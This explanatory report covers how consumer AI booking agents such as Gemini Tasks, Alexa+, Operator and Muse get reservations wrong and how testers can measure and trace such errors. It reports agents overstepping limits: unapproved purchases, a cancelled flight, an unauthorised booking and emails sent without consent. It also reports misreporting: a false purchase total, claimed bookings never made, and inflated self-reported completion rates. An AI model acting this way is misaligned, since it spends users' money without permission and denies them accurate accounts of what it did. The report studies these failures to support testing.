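# Booking errors by consumer AI agents and how to measure them

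## What a booking agent does and what counts as a correct booking

A booking agent is an AI system that makes reservations for a user through a website, a direct software connection or a phone call. The user asks in ordinary language for a table, a hotel room or a ticket, and the agent finds the business, checks what is available and books it. The agent sometimes gets the day, time, venue or party size wrong, and the user may not find out until they arrive.

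Several large technology companies offer consumers agents of this kind in late 2026. Google's is Tasks, a mode of its Gemini app. It launched in May as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers only, and became free in six countries on 17 November (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Tasks can now phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026). Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa+, reserves tables through connected booking services. OpenAI's ChatGPT took over the functions of Operator, a browser-based agent released in January 2025. Meta's assistant, Muse, also shops.

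What these products can do depends partly on which sites allow them. Amazon blocks Muse from shopping on its site, Steele notes, and United Airlines has announced a policy that restricts AI agents on its platform. A tester should know about such blocks beforehand, because a failure caused by a block is not evidence of how well the agent books.

### From request to reservation

Suppose a user types "Book a table for four at Rosa's on Friday at 7, indoors" on Monday 7 December 2026. The agent handles the request in seven stages.

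1. **Interpret the words.** "Friday" becomes 11 December, "7" becomes 19:00, and "indoors" becomes a condition on the table.
2. **Identify the venue.** There may be several restaurants called Rosa's, or one Rosa's with two branches. The agent can use the user's location or ask. Alexa+, for instance, may ask which city the user is in before it suggests restaurants, according to Amazon's notes for developers.
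3. **Look up availability.** The agent finds out which times Rosa's has free that evening for a party of four.
4. **Choose a slot.** This is easy if 19:00 is free. If the nearest times are 18:30 and 19:30, the agent needs some ground for picking one, or has to go back to the user.
5. **Enter the details.** These are the party size, date and time, the user's name and contact details, and any note about seating.
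6. **Commit.** The agent presses the last button, sends the final instruction to the booking service, or says yes to the person on the phone. Until now a mistake cost nothing to fix. From here on the restaurant is holding a table, perhaps with a cancellation fee attached.
7. **Report back.** The agent tells the user what it booked.

In real runs, the agent may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to stage 3 if a slot disappears while it is typing. But each stage uses what the earlier ones produced, so an early mistake can go unnoticed through many later stages. If the user means Friday 11 December and the agent takes "Friday" to mean the 18th, it will look up the 18th, find a table, fill in the form properly and receive a confirmation. The booking will be a week late even though every stage after the first went well.

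### Booking through a web browser

An agent on this route uses the same booking page as a person. It receives a screenshot of the page, or the page's text and structure, and the model produces one action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Software carries out the action, the page changes, and the agent receives the new version. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished.

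An agent that fills in online booking forms can book at any restaurant that has one, without a special arrangement between the restaurant and the agent's maker. The form often has a box for requests such as an indoor table. But these forms were designed for people. Many open with a default booking, such as two people tonight, and an agent that overlooks the default will book it.

Rijo reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026) that Gemini's task mode signs into websites with stored passwords, and that Google acknowledges the agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. One reason it leaves that click to the user is that some websites will not let an agent complete a checkout, as Faisal explains in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026). Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) previewed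 a similar feature for phone apps, which would book a ride in the background while the owner did something else.

A handback matters for testing because an agent that fills in everything correctly but leaves the last click to the user has not yet made a reservation. If the user misses the message, they won't have a table.

### Booking through a direct connection

Some booking agents exchange structured messages with the booking service without using a web page. For example, Amazon's documentation, last modified in July 2026, describes the interface that a service must implement before Alexa+ can reserve tables through it. The interface has four operations: check availability, create a reservation, update a reservation and delete a reservation.

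For the table at Rosa's, the availability check includes the restaurant's ID, a party size of 4, and the start and end of a time window, such as `2026-12-11T18:00` to `2026-12-11T21:00`. The service returns up to 50 free slots, each containing only a date and time. Alexa+ then sends the creation call with the restaurant's ID, the party size, one date and time, and the user's name, email address and phone number. Before sending this call, Alexa+ checks that it has the user's permission to share those personal details, and asks for it if not. Giving this permission does not mean the user has approved the date or the venue.

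If the call succeeds, the service returns a reservation ID with the party size, the date and time, and the user's details. Otherwise it returns an error code. The main ones are these:

| Error code | Returned by | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| RestaurantNotFoundError | Both calls | The service has no restaurant with that ID |
| BelowMinPartySizeError, AboveMaxPartySizeError | Both calls | The party is too small or too large; the service may add the limit |
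| NotFarEnoughInAdvanceError, TooFarInAdvanceError | Availability check | The date is too near or too distant; the service may add the earliest or latest date it accepts |
| PastCutoffError | Availability check | The deadline for booking that slot has passed |
| CreditCardRequiredError | Availability check | The restaurant wants a card to hold the table and none is available |
| ReservationSlotNotAvailable | Creation call | The slot is not free |
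| OverlappingReservationDetected | Creation call | The request clashes with another reservation |
| RequestTimeoutError | Both calls | The request ran out of time |

These codes cover only requests that the service cannot carry out, which excludes valid requests for the wrong thing. For example, a creation call for the evening of Friday 18 December succeeds because the date is valid, even if the user wanted a different date.

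The interface also has no field for seating or notes, so the agent cannot send the request for an indoor table through it. An agent that books the table anyway should tell the user that the indoor seat is unconfirmed. Times are sent without a time zone. If a user in New York asks for a table in Chicago at seven, the booking is correct only if Alexa+ and the booking service both interpret 19:00 as Chicago time. The details returned after a successful creation call do not include the restaurant, so an agent that sent the ID of the wrong Rosa's cannot detect the mistake from the response.

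Amazon labels the creation call "non-idempotent", meaning that sending it twice can have a different effect from sending it once. If the first call times out, the restaurant may have booked the table without the agent receiving confirmation. Sending the call again may then create a second reservation, unless the service detects the overlap and rejects the request. The update and delete calls are idempotent, so repeating them is harmless.

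### Booking by phone

Many restaurants take reservations only by phone, and Google designed Duplex to make such calls. The 2018 version could converse naturally only in narrow fields for which Google had trained it in depth, according to Google Research's *Google Duplex*. Google demonstrated it with a hair appointment and a call to a restaurant. Google has since built Duplex into Gemini Tasks, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* (20 November 2026). The current system no longer needs separate training for each line of business. It works from a written description of the job, which can include acceptable alternatives.

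GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) gives the fullest account of a call from the user's side, drawing on Google's engineering post and its instructions for callers. Before dialling, Gemini shows the user a brief with the number it will ring and the information it will share. The user can then add, for example, that 19:30 would also do, or that they would rather have no table than an outdoor one. The person who answers at the restaurant hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line.

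If the brief for Rosa's allows 19:00 or 19:30, indoors only, Gemini can accept an indoor table at 19:30 when the host has nothing at 19:00. Google says Gemini ends the call and reports back if the offer falls outside the brief, such as a terrace table at 19:00. It does the same if the restaurant wants a deposit, because it cannot give a card number or pay over the phone. The user gets a summary and a transcript and decides what to do. GeekRadar recommends reading what the restaurant actually agreed to, especially if it could offer only a place on the waiting list.

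Approving the brief lets the user check the first two stages, interpretation and venue, before the agent acts, but not the stages that follow. On a noisy line, a pause may mean that the host is checking the diary, and a second voice may belong to a customer at the counter. Google uses specialised audio and timing models to help the agent judge when to speak, but GeekRadar points out that Google's post gives no booking success rate for noisy restaurants.

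The phone route is also harder for outsiders to test. It is open only to adults in the United States who have a personal Google account and a device set to English, and Rijo reports that calling is unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Businesses can opt out. According to Faisal, Google has not announced a public programming interface for the calls, so outside testers have no official way to automate hundreds of them.

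### When a booking is correct

A constraint is one condition the booking must meet. The example request has five: Rosa's, 11 December, 19:00, four people, and an indoor table. The end state is what the booking system contains when the agent stops, whether that system is an online service or a paper diary. A booking is correct when the end state meets every constraint.

A booking is correct only if it meets every constraint in the user's request, because a booking that is mostly right is usually unusable. Suppose a user asks for an indoor table for four at Rosa's at 19:00 on a particular Friday. If the agent books the wrong Friday, it meets four of the five constraints, but the party has no table on the day they need it. Some constraints are unstated, such as that the user wants only one reservation and has not agreed to any charge the agent did not mention. A request can also have several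 correct bookings, as when the user would accept either 19:00 or 19:30. If Rosa's is full all evening, the correct outcome is no reservation, and the agent should report that.

The definition leaves out the transcript, the record of the agent's steps and messages. A transcript can show sensible steps and a closing message that repeats the user's request word for word, while the restaurant has recorded something else or nothing. The agent may have filled in the form but never submitted it, mistaken a place on the waiting list for a table, or sent the booking request twice after a timeout and reported one booking. An agent can also open the wrong menu several times and still book the right table.

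The definition fits phone bookings slightly less well, because the host can also make an error. If the agent says "Friday the eleventh" and the host repeats it but writes the name on Saturday's page, the booking is wrong by its end state, although the agent said nothing wrong. A test of whether users get their tables should still count it as wrong. Determining who made the mistake is a separate task that requires the transcript.

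### Testing the whole job

Task-level evaluation applies this definition directly. The tester gives the agent a whole job, from the user's request to the finished reservation, and checks the result. Testers can instead test individual steps, such as whether the model turns "Friday at 7" into the right date and time or finds the date picker on a web page.

Testing each stage of a booking separately is cheaper than testing whole bookings and makes errors easier to fix, but it can make an agent look better than it is. An agent that gets each of the seven stages right 98% of the time would get the whole booking right only about 87% of the time if the errors were independent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the 87% is only an illustration. Measuring the true rate reliably requires running whole bookings.

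Amazon gives developers a conversation script that runs through all four reservation operations with mock data, so they can check that their software is connected correctly. Passing this test doesn't show that the agent will book what the user asked for. A service could pass and still receive bookings for the wrong Friday from Alexa+, because a working connection will also transmit a wrong date.

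To check a booking, a tester has to look at the records where the reservation is stored. In Woodward's example for Gemini Tasks, which Steele retells, the agent phoned two nearby dealerships about a service appointment for a minivan and found a time that fitted Woodward's calendar. To score that run, a tester would need the dealership's appointment book as well as the agent's summary. On the direct route, Amazon's interface has no operation for looking up an existing reservation, so the tester has to read the end state from the booking service's own records.

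## Errors that users and restaurants have reported

Most public evidence about booking errors comes from reviewers who gave an agent their own errands for a week or a month and wrote down what happened. Users' social media posts and restaurant owners' accounts add a few incidents. The errors can be grouped by what was wrong: the date, the time, the venue or address, the party size, some other condition, or an action that nobody requested. Reviewers have described a wrong date and an unrequested purchase in detail, but the only evidence of wrong party sizes is one restaurateur's testimony.

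### Wrong dates and times

The fullest account of a wrong date is *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*, which The Verge published in 2025. Tuohy tested Alexa+ for about a week while Amazon was offering it as an early trial. The assistant could book only through four partner services, and Tuohy tried three of them.

For the restaurant task, Tuohy asked for a dinner for two in downtown Charleston the next evening at seven. Alexa+ offered three restaurants. Tuohy picked a French one and then changed the day, asking Alexa+ to "make it for two weeks on Friday". Alexa+ replied that a table was free on Friday, July 31st, at 7 pm, and asked whether to book it. Tuohy said yes. OpenTable, the reservation platform, then texted a confirmation for Thursday, July 31st.

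Alexa+ had offered Friday 31 July, but in 2025 that date fell on a Thursday. Two people might count the weeks in "two weeks on Friday" differently, but any reading gives a Friday, so the Thursday table was wrong. Tuohy had approved the booking before it went through and didn't notice the error, because Alexa+ had asked about the weekday Tuohy wanted and few people check a weekday against a calendar.

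Tuohy told Alexa+ to move the reservation to Friday, August 1st, and it updated both the reservation and Tuohy's calendar. A test that checked only the final reservation would record a success. But the reservation was wrong when the agent first stopped, and it was corrected only because Tuohy read a text from OpenTable.

In the second task, Alexa+ found balcony seats for a concert at $98.15 each through Ticketmaster and reached a checkout page with Tuohy's card details filled in. The run went well, but Tuohy cancelled there, so it did not test the purchase. For the third task, Tuohy asked for an electrician to visit in a week. Alexa+ sent a request through Thumbtack, a service that finds local tradespeople, and promised updates. Hours later, Alexa+ had reported nothing, and the electrician had texted Tuohy asking for a call or text to arrange a time. Tuohy counted two of the three tests as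 failures and found that booking the table took longer than using OpenTable's own app.

OpenAI's Operator also got a date wrong on a calendar in a Washington Post test from early 2025 that the NZ Herald republished. The reviewer mentions the error only in passing and doesn't say what the request was or how far off the date was.

None of the hands-on reviews describes a table booked for the wrong hour. This may be chance, since the reviewers made very few bookings. It may also be because people usually state the hour outright but often give the day as "tomorrow" or "Friday", which the agent has to convert into a date.

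### Wrong venues and addresses

The clearest location errors involve parking and rides. In TechCrunch's one-week trial of Operator, *OpenAI Agent Helped Me Move* (2025), the reviewer asked for parking near a new apartment. Operator recommended two garages and described both as a short walk away. One was a 20-minute walk and the other a 30-minute walk, because Operator had searched with the wrong address. The reviewer noticed the error before paying for a space.

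Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* describes an attempt to order an Uber ride in which Alexa+ got both the home address and the destination wrong. The reviewer, who had used Alexa+ since October 2025, suspected a typo in the account and asked Alexa+ for the home address. It gave the right one, so the assistant had access to the correct address, and the error arose somewhere between that record and the ride request.

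Neither incident involves a restaurant, and there is no good report of an agent booking the wrong restaurant or the wrong branch of a chain. *AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026) cites a September 2026 survey by the travel company Greetwell, in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations had been sent to a place or activity that did not exist. The survey measured recommendations, so this figure is not a rate of wrong bookings. An agent that tries to book a table at a restaurant that does not exist will usually fail, since there is nobody to take the booking.

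### Wrong party sizes

The evidence here comes from restaurants. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that AI bookings are "most prone to errors" and the most likely to be cancelled. Barmann (2026) relays the remark in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* and gives the example of a table for five booked for a party of two. If the restaurant holds the larger table, it loses three seats for the evening.

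Signorelli sees both the bookings and the guests who turn up, which reviewers of a single product do not. But Barmann's account includes no figures or explanation of how the restaurant tells an AI booking from one that a person typed. It is also unclear who made the mistake. The agent may have entered five when the user asked for two, or the user may have asked for five and then come with one friend. The restaurant would need the user's original request to tell which happened.

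No reviewer has published a comparable case from the user's side, with the request and the resulting reservation next to each other.

### Ignored conditions

An agent can get the date, place and party size right and still miss something else the user asked for. The garages that Operator found for TechCrunch's reviewer were over budget and too far away. Understanding AI, a newsletter, tested Operator on a shopping list of 16 items. Operator put 13 in the cart and left out the pineapple, the onions and the pasta sauce. A second attempt took more than 30 minutes and several interventions. During that attempt, Operator wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery. The reviewer ordered the same 16 items by hand in less than four minutes.

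This error is easy to see in shopping because the user can compare the list with the cart. A restaurant reservation may not show that a condition is missing. If the agent never passes on a request for an indoor table, the confirmation will still have the right name, date and time. This may be one reason there is no good published report of an agent losing a seating or dietary request.

Some apparent errors happen because the user has not yet stated a requirement. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) asked Muse to look for vintage electronics on eBay twice a day but did not specify their condition. The first list included items in poor condition. Radochia then specified new or excellent condition and a fixed price, and the later lists were right.

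### Actions nobody asked for

In the most expensive incidents, the agent did something the user had not requested. The Washington Post's reviewer asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found some for $5.99 at a grocery service with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart, where the reviewer had saved a credit card. The reviewer walked away from the computer and a few minutes later received an alert from the card's app. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority charge and several fees, for a total of about $31, which it reported as $19.68.

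OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before purchases and other significant steps. According to the NZ Herald, OpenAI told the reviewer that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask. The false total matters as much to a tester as the purchase, because anyone relying on Operator's summary would have known about the eggs but would have had the cost wrong by nearly $12.

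Several later reports concern Instinct, a personal assistant that people message through WhatsApp or iMessage and can connect to their email and credit card. One user asked it for the cancellation terms of a flight, and it cancelled the flight. In another case, it made a restaurant booking that a man in Los Angeles had not authorised, and he had to pay a $200 fee. Both stories began as posts on X. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) retells them but does not give the users' exact requests. The $200 is a no-show fee in the article's headline but a cancellation fee in its text, so it is unclear whether the restaurant booking was missed or cancelled.

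The evidence that Instinct sometimes acts without approval is better, though it involves email. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Instinct sent a reply to a company's press representative while Bhatia was still drafting it. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the same behaviour during the product's private testing. Bhatia otherwise found Instinct useful for errands such as shortlisting hotels and claiming missing airline points.

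Pine AI, which sells its own assistant, gives another example in a blog post about how assistants recover from mistakes. A user asked for car rental quotes at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and the assistant booked a car.

In the egg, flight and car cases, the user had asked only for information. A test containing only booking requests would miss this kind of error, so it also needs requests such as "What does Rosa's have free on Friday?", where the correct outcome is an answer and no change to the reservation book.

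### Jobs the agent did not finish

Some failures leave the user with no booking. *Meta's Muse AI took over real life tasks, here's where it failed* (The News International, 2026) summarises a writer's September 2026 trial of Muse on a long list of household tasks. Muse sorted an inbox and found an unused subscription on a card statement. It could not organise a birthday party at a trampoline park, and a Google login stopped it from completing a school form. For an annual medical check-up, Muse collected the writer's date of birth and part of a Social Security number, but could not get past the insurance verification. A membership renewal failed when the payment page timed out.

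These count as failures in any test of whether the agent does the job. If the agent reports them, they harm the user less than a wrong booking does, because the user knows there is no appointment and can make one. Tuohy's electrician request was worse because Alexa+ promised updates and sent none. The one clear case of an agent catching its own error comes from the same Muse test. Muse added unwanted same-day delivery fees to a cookie order and noticed them before the order was cancelled.

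### Bookings that went right

Restaurant bookings come out fairly well in the hands-on tests. Four reviewers who had an agent book a table reported the following results:

| Review | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NZ Herald | Operator, early 2025 | Booked successfully; the reviewer gives no details |
| *OpenAI Agent Helped Me Move* | Operator, early 2025 | Booked a nearby Greek restaurant at an acceptable price, after the reviewer had answered six or more questions |
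| Tuohy | Alexa+, mid-2025 | Booked a Thursday instead of a Friday; corrected when Tuohy asked |
| Consumer Reports | Alexa+, late 2025 or soon after | Booked a local Italian restaurant without trouble |

Three of the four bookings were right at the first attempt, as far as the reviewers could tell, but none of the three reviews describes checking the restaurant's records or turning up for the meal. The number of questions the agent asked in the second case made TechCrunch's reviewer wonder at what point it would be quicker to book the table without help. *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings*, a regular user's article in Tom's Guide, reports that handing the whole job to ChatGPT's agent saves a lot of time.

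Reviews from the second half of 2026 are mostly favourable but include little about restaurant bookings. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Gemini operate phone apps by tapping and scrolling. It compared Uber prices for a trip to the airport, and after some back-and-forth it added groceries to a basket and repeated an old coffee order. Gemini left each payment to Singh. Neither Singh's errands nor Radochia's week with Muse included a restaurant booking. Muse could not yet telephone restaurants during Radochia's test. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that Meta added calls for paying users on 12 November.

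The most detailed account of Gemini successfully booking by phone comes from Google. In Woodward's dealership example, Gemini called both businesses at once and booked the appointment in less than five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). The example shows that Gemini can book an appointment by phone, but not how often it succeeds, because a company has no reason to choose a failed attempt as its launch example.

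### Complaints about bots

Restaurants also complain about automated bookings that contain no error. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a recent call to Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, who takes reservations by phone every day. The caller had a realistic voice but turned out to be an AI, and Strauss told it never to call again. He did not want to deal with it at all, and nothing in the article suggests that it had the wrong day or party size.

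Other complaints concern speed. Barmann tried to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco the moment the restaurant released its tables. Every table for the month was gone within about 90 seconds, and Barmann doubts that people alone could have taken them. If agents did take them, that is unfair to slower customers, but each booking may have matched its user's request and would then count as a success by that measure.

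Signorelli's remark about AI bookings mixes cancellations with errors, but a high cancellation rate need not come from errors. A user whose agent can easily reserve tables may book several and cancel all but one. A measure of reliability based on restaurants' reports should therefore count as errors only bookings whose details were wrong.

Faisal reports that Resy, another reservation platform, has banned bots. According to Direct Message News, Resy temporarily suspended one Instinct user's account after the assistant repeatedly tried to make reservations. A tester who runs an agent many times against a live booking site can expect similar treatment.

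### Why the reports give no error rate

Incident counts can't be used to compare products because the number of bookings that each agent made is missing. Suppose that 20 users of each of two agents post about a wrong date. If the first agent made 2,000 bookings and the second 200,000, the reported error rates are 1% and 0.01%. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) found on 30 November that nobody had published comprehensive figures on the disruption to British restaurants. British regulators have invited consumers to report problems with personal agents, but complaints would still not show the total number of bookings.

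People are also more likely to write about a failed booking than a successful one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 bookings and gets 2% of them wrong. If one in ten users with a wrong booking posts about it, and one in a thousand of the other users posts about theirs, 20 posts will describe failures and about 10 will describe successes. Failures would make up about two thirds of the posts, even though 98% of the bookings were right.

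Some errors are never made public, which biases the reports in the other direction. Tuohy learned of the wrong date from OpenTable's text message, and the Washington Post's reviewer learned of the egg purchase from a card alert. A restaurant that keeps a paper diary may send no message, so its customers discover the error only when they arrive, and they may blame the restaurant or their own memory. Published incidents therefore over-represent errors that trigger a notification or a charge.

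Products also change faster than reviews appear. Steele reports that Gemini Tasks got its present name only in October 2026. In November, Google added phone calls and a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Muse could not make calls when reviewers tried it in September. The Operator and Alexa+ reviews are older still, from 2025. They are poor evidence of how often current agents fail, but they are still useful as a source of test cases. For example, anyone can give a current agent Tuohy's request and see which day it books.

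Better industry data would solve only part of the problem. A booking platform could count the reservations that agents make and those that users later change or cancel. But it does not have the users' original requests, and a cancellation may mean only that someone's plans changed. Measuring an error rate requires matching each request with the resulting reservation. The companies that run the agents hold the requests, so outsiders can get matched pairs on any scale only by making their own requests.

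## Finding the step at which a booking went wrong

The same booking error can have different causes, each needing a different fix. A tester finds the cause by starting with the wrong detail in the reservation and tracing it back to the earliest place in the run's log where that detail is wrong. The log should contain the user's request, the model's text and actions, everything the website or booking service returned, and the agent's final message.

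Suppose a user asks on Monday 7 December for a table at Rosa's on Friday, and the agent books Friday 18 December instead of the 11th. Any of these runs could have produced that booking:

| Cause | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Misread request | The first availability check is already for 18 December |
| Lost condition | Early checks are for 11 December, but after the agent switches to Rosa's other branch they are for the 18th |
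| Slip on the date picker | The model's text gives 11 December, but the page registers the 18th, which sits one row lower in the calendar |
| Near match | The check for 11 December finds no table, and the agent books the 18th without asking |
| No final check | The agent selects the 11th, the page jumps to the next Friday with a free table, and the agent submits the form without reading the date again |

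A program that calculates dates would prevent the misreading but not the misplaced click. To check a suspected cause, the tester can restart the run just before the suspect step with the right value supplied. If the booking comes out right in several reruns with the correction and still goes wrong without it, the tester has probably found the cause.

Tracing an error to a step works only if the log records what the page registered as well as what the agent tried to do. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock sites for *WebPageBench*, including ones for hotel search and rail ticketing. The sites log the value they receive whenever someone picks a date, a city or a number of guests.

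The error may also be in the test. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines a flight task whose answer key required the agent to refuse a cancellation and change nothing. An agent that refused and then booked the customer a new flight would have failed, although the airline's policy allowed that.

### Misreading the request

The first date in the agent's searches or forms is the best evidence of how it read "Friday" or "tomorrow". If that date is wrong, the error came before any clicking or booking. A mismatched weekday and date also suggests that the agent misread the day, as when Alexa+ offered "Friday, July 31st" although July 31st was a Thursday.

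Published examples of date and time errors come mostly from small or older models. *ProEvent* (2026) describes Qwen3-32B failing to turn a weekday into a date. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven small models on time zones, clock changes, relative days and other calendar arithmetic. On 500 questions phrased like everyday requests, GPT-5-nano got 73% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 58%. The study capped answers at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, whereas a booking agent can reason for longer or call a calendar program, so the scores are a poor guide to how often such an agent misreads a date. They are more useful for choosing test cases, such as bookings in another time zone or close to a clock change.

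*OfficePrism* (2026) found a date error in a larger model, Kimi K3, running inside the programming agent Claude Code. The agent had to list employees whose contracts expired before 31 December 2025, and it left one out because it treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December 2025. Its wording showed no sign of the error, so a tester should recalculate the dates rather than rely on the model's explanation.

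The tester should also check that the model had today's date in its input. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), users returned to a conversation after a scheduled event had passed. The assistants treated the event as past in 54 of 132 responses, and in 110 of 134 when the researchers supplied the time information.

Time-zone errors usually shift the hour by the difference between two zones. If a user in New York asks for a table in Chicago at 7 p.m. and the call that creates the booking contains 18:00, the agent has probably treated 7 p.m. as New York time. When several places share a name, the city or venue ID in the first search shows which one the agent chose.

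### The Washington case

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually clear example of a misread place name. The benchmark, from the bank Capital One, has 525 tasks in which a simulated user asks an assistant to search for and book travel, meals and entertainment. The assistant uses direct software calls rather than web pages.

In this run the user wanted a trip to Colorado Springs, including a flight from Washington on 6 July 2026, a hotel with a pool, gym and spa, information about attractions, and a rental car with a tow hitch and wheelchair access. The reference solution had 13 calls, starting with a flight search with "Washington" as the departure city.

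The assistant was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. It took "Washington" to mean the state and searched for flights from cities there. The first search found nothing. From turn 3 to turn 9 the assistant tried Spokane, Tacoma and different dates, and again found nothing. At turn 15 the user objected: "I said Washington, not Seattle!" The assistant kept trying cities in Washington State until turn 21. At turn 22 it entered "Washington" as the departure city, found five flights and booked one. The conversation had a limit of 25 turns, and the assistant never started on the hotel, the attractions or the car. It completed 2 of the 13 required calls.

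The log contains two separate faults. First, the assistant misread "Washington", as the departure city in its early searches shows. An empty result did not expose the mistake, because a search from the wrong city returns the same thing as a search on a day without flights. The assistant then failed to act on the user's correction, which added another seven turns. Teaching the assistant that "Washington" is ambiguous would fix only the first fault.

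A judge model scored the conversation 4.67 out of 5, though the job was only 2/13 complete. The judge was rating helpfulness and coherence, and a polite, consistent conversation can score well on both even if the agent doesn't finish the job. Claude Opus 4.6 made all nine required calls in a trip-planning task that covered the same four services, and the judge gave it 5.0, a third of a point more.

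Winata and colleagues also compared the judge with six human raters on 60 conversations and found moderate correlations, 0.46 for coherence and 0.53 for helpfulness. Because the raters were scoring the same two qualities, even perfect agreement would not have shown that the judge could detect a missing hotel.

### Losing a condition during a long run

An agent may start with every condition in the request and later drop one. The log then contains an early search or plan that includes the condition and a later one that omits it.

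*LiveGeo* (2026) gives a similar but more complicated example. Grok 4.5 had to arrange a one-hour dinner for eight people on low budgets. It had to replace its first booking and chose a branch of Flat Iron whose listing gave a maximum party size of seven. The booking tool confirmed a table for eight anyway. The model's final justification covered the budget, vegetarian options, opening hours and confirmation, but not the limit of seven.

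*LiveGeo* classifies this as a failure to keep a constraint while replanning, and attributes it partly to the booking tool. The log also shows that the model had not lost track of the limit, because it noted the conflict twice in its reasoning text before relying on the confirmation. It needed to ask the restaurant or the user which figure was right. Reminding it of the party size would probably not have helped.

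Benchmark averages are weaker evidence than individual logs that an agent lost a user's conditions. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 228 travel requests and a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents to search. The agents wrote day-by-day itineraries, and a program compared each detail with a database hidden from the agents. For OpenAI's o3, the share of plans that met the user's preferences fell from 55% on simple requests to 28% on complex ones. Xu and colleagues attribute such falls to fact-checking, which they say leaves the models less capacity for the user's preferences.

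The number of preferences alone could explain much of the fall in success between simple and complex requests. The simple requests had one to four preferences and the complex ones had two to eight. If an agent meets each preference independently at a constant rate, doubling the number of preferences lowers a 55% success rate to about 31%, even if the agent forgets none of them. To show that an agent forgets preferences, a tester would have to find where one disappears from the log.

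### Slips on date pickers and menus

An agent can have the right date and still select the wrong one on a web page. The log then has the right date in the model's text and a different date in the page's record.

*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) found that on BookingArena, a set of booking tasks, Operator often chose a date one day off, such as 14 May when the request was for 15 May. Operator met a larger share of the constraints than any other agent in the comparison, but completed few whole tasks, largely because of these date errors.

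A one-day error can also come from the website. Some software stores a date as midnight in one time zone and displays it in another, which can move it to the previous day. In that case, the agent clicks the 15th and the site saves the 14th.

Sometimes an agent cannot operate a control at all. *ClawBench* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 could not select cells in the weekly grid of Doodle, a scheduling site. It tried about a dozen workarounds in code and gave up after 47 turns. Another run entered the four dates one at a time and passed. The failed run submitted nothing, so its log shows repeated attempts on one control and no committed value.

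A tester can find out whether a page control is causing an error by changing only that control. Emelyanov and colleagues built a mock hotel site that can use a popup calendar, a calendar that is always open, a single field for both dates, or a box for typing the date, while the request and the conditions for success stay the same. Their published results don't separate these versions, so they don't yet show which date picker causes the most errors. *ComponentBench* (2026) is another benchmark for locating failures in particular page components.

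Agents on a direct connection make a similar error when they fill in the wrong fields, and the evidence is a value in the call that has no basis in the request. In one of T1-Bench's cruise tasks, GPT-5.4-nano added a ship tier that the user had not mentioned and an invalid, empty list of durations. It made 21 failed attempts with values like these and never reached the booking.

### Settling for a near match

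When the requested option is missing, an agent may book a similar one. The log then contains a reply that lacks the requested option, followed by a booking for something else, with no message to the user in between. If the agent asked and the user agreed, the substitution is not an error.

Agents may also fill gaps with unverified details. Xu and colleagues found that when a first search failed, agents tended to ignore instructions to search again and supplied the missing details from memory. Flight and train numbers and departure and arrival times were often wrong. On complex requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 69% of the details right, while GPT-4o got 51%. A tester can catch unverified details by checking the agent's plan for any that don't appear in the pages it retrieved.

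More searching seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. All 11 models searched more and got more details right on complex requests than on simple ones. But across models, the number of searches is only weakly related to accuracy. On the complex requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 66% of details right with about 8 tool calls per task, while Qwen3-VL-235B got 46% right with 29.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Xu and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to live booking. A real site would usually return an error message for an invented flight number, but it would not return one for an invented claim that a restaurant has indoor tables.

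*CRAB-Bench* (2026) studied agents that made bookings for simulated trips. Of 356 failures that left the wrong result in the booking system, 23% were trips with the wrong items. Some agents also booked a hotel or attraction before telling the user its name, so the user could not object to a substitute before it was booked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 84 times.

### Stopping without checking

Some agents report a booking they never made. In another T1-Bench run, the user chose a flight and supplied the passenger's name and card. GPT-5.4-nano replied that it was "booking FL535 for Jennifer Smith" but never sent the booking call. The judge model scored this conversation 5.0. In such a log, the last message describes an action missing from the list of calls.

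How often an agent reports an unfinished task as finished depends partly on the harness, the software that shows pages to the model and carries out its actions. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 of WebPageBench's tasks, but the sites' logs showed it had finished 59%. With OpenHands, it reported finishing 64%, and the logs showed it had finished 62.5%.

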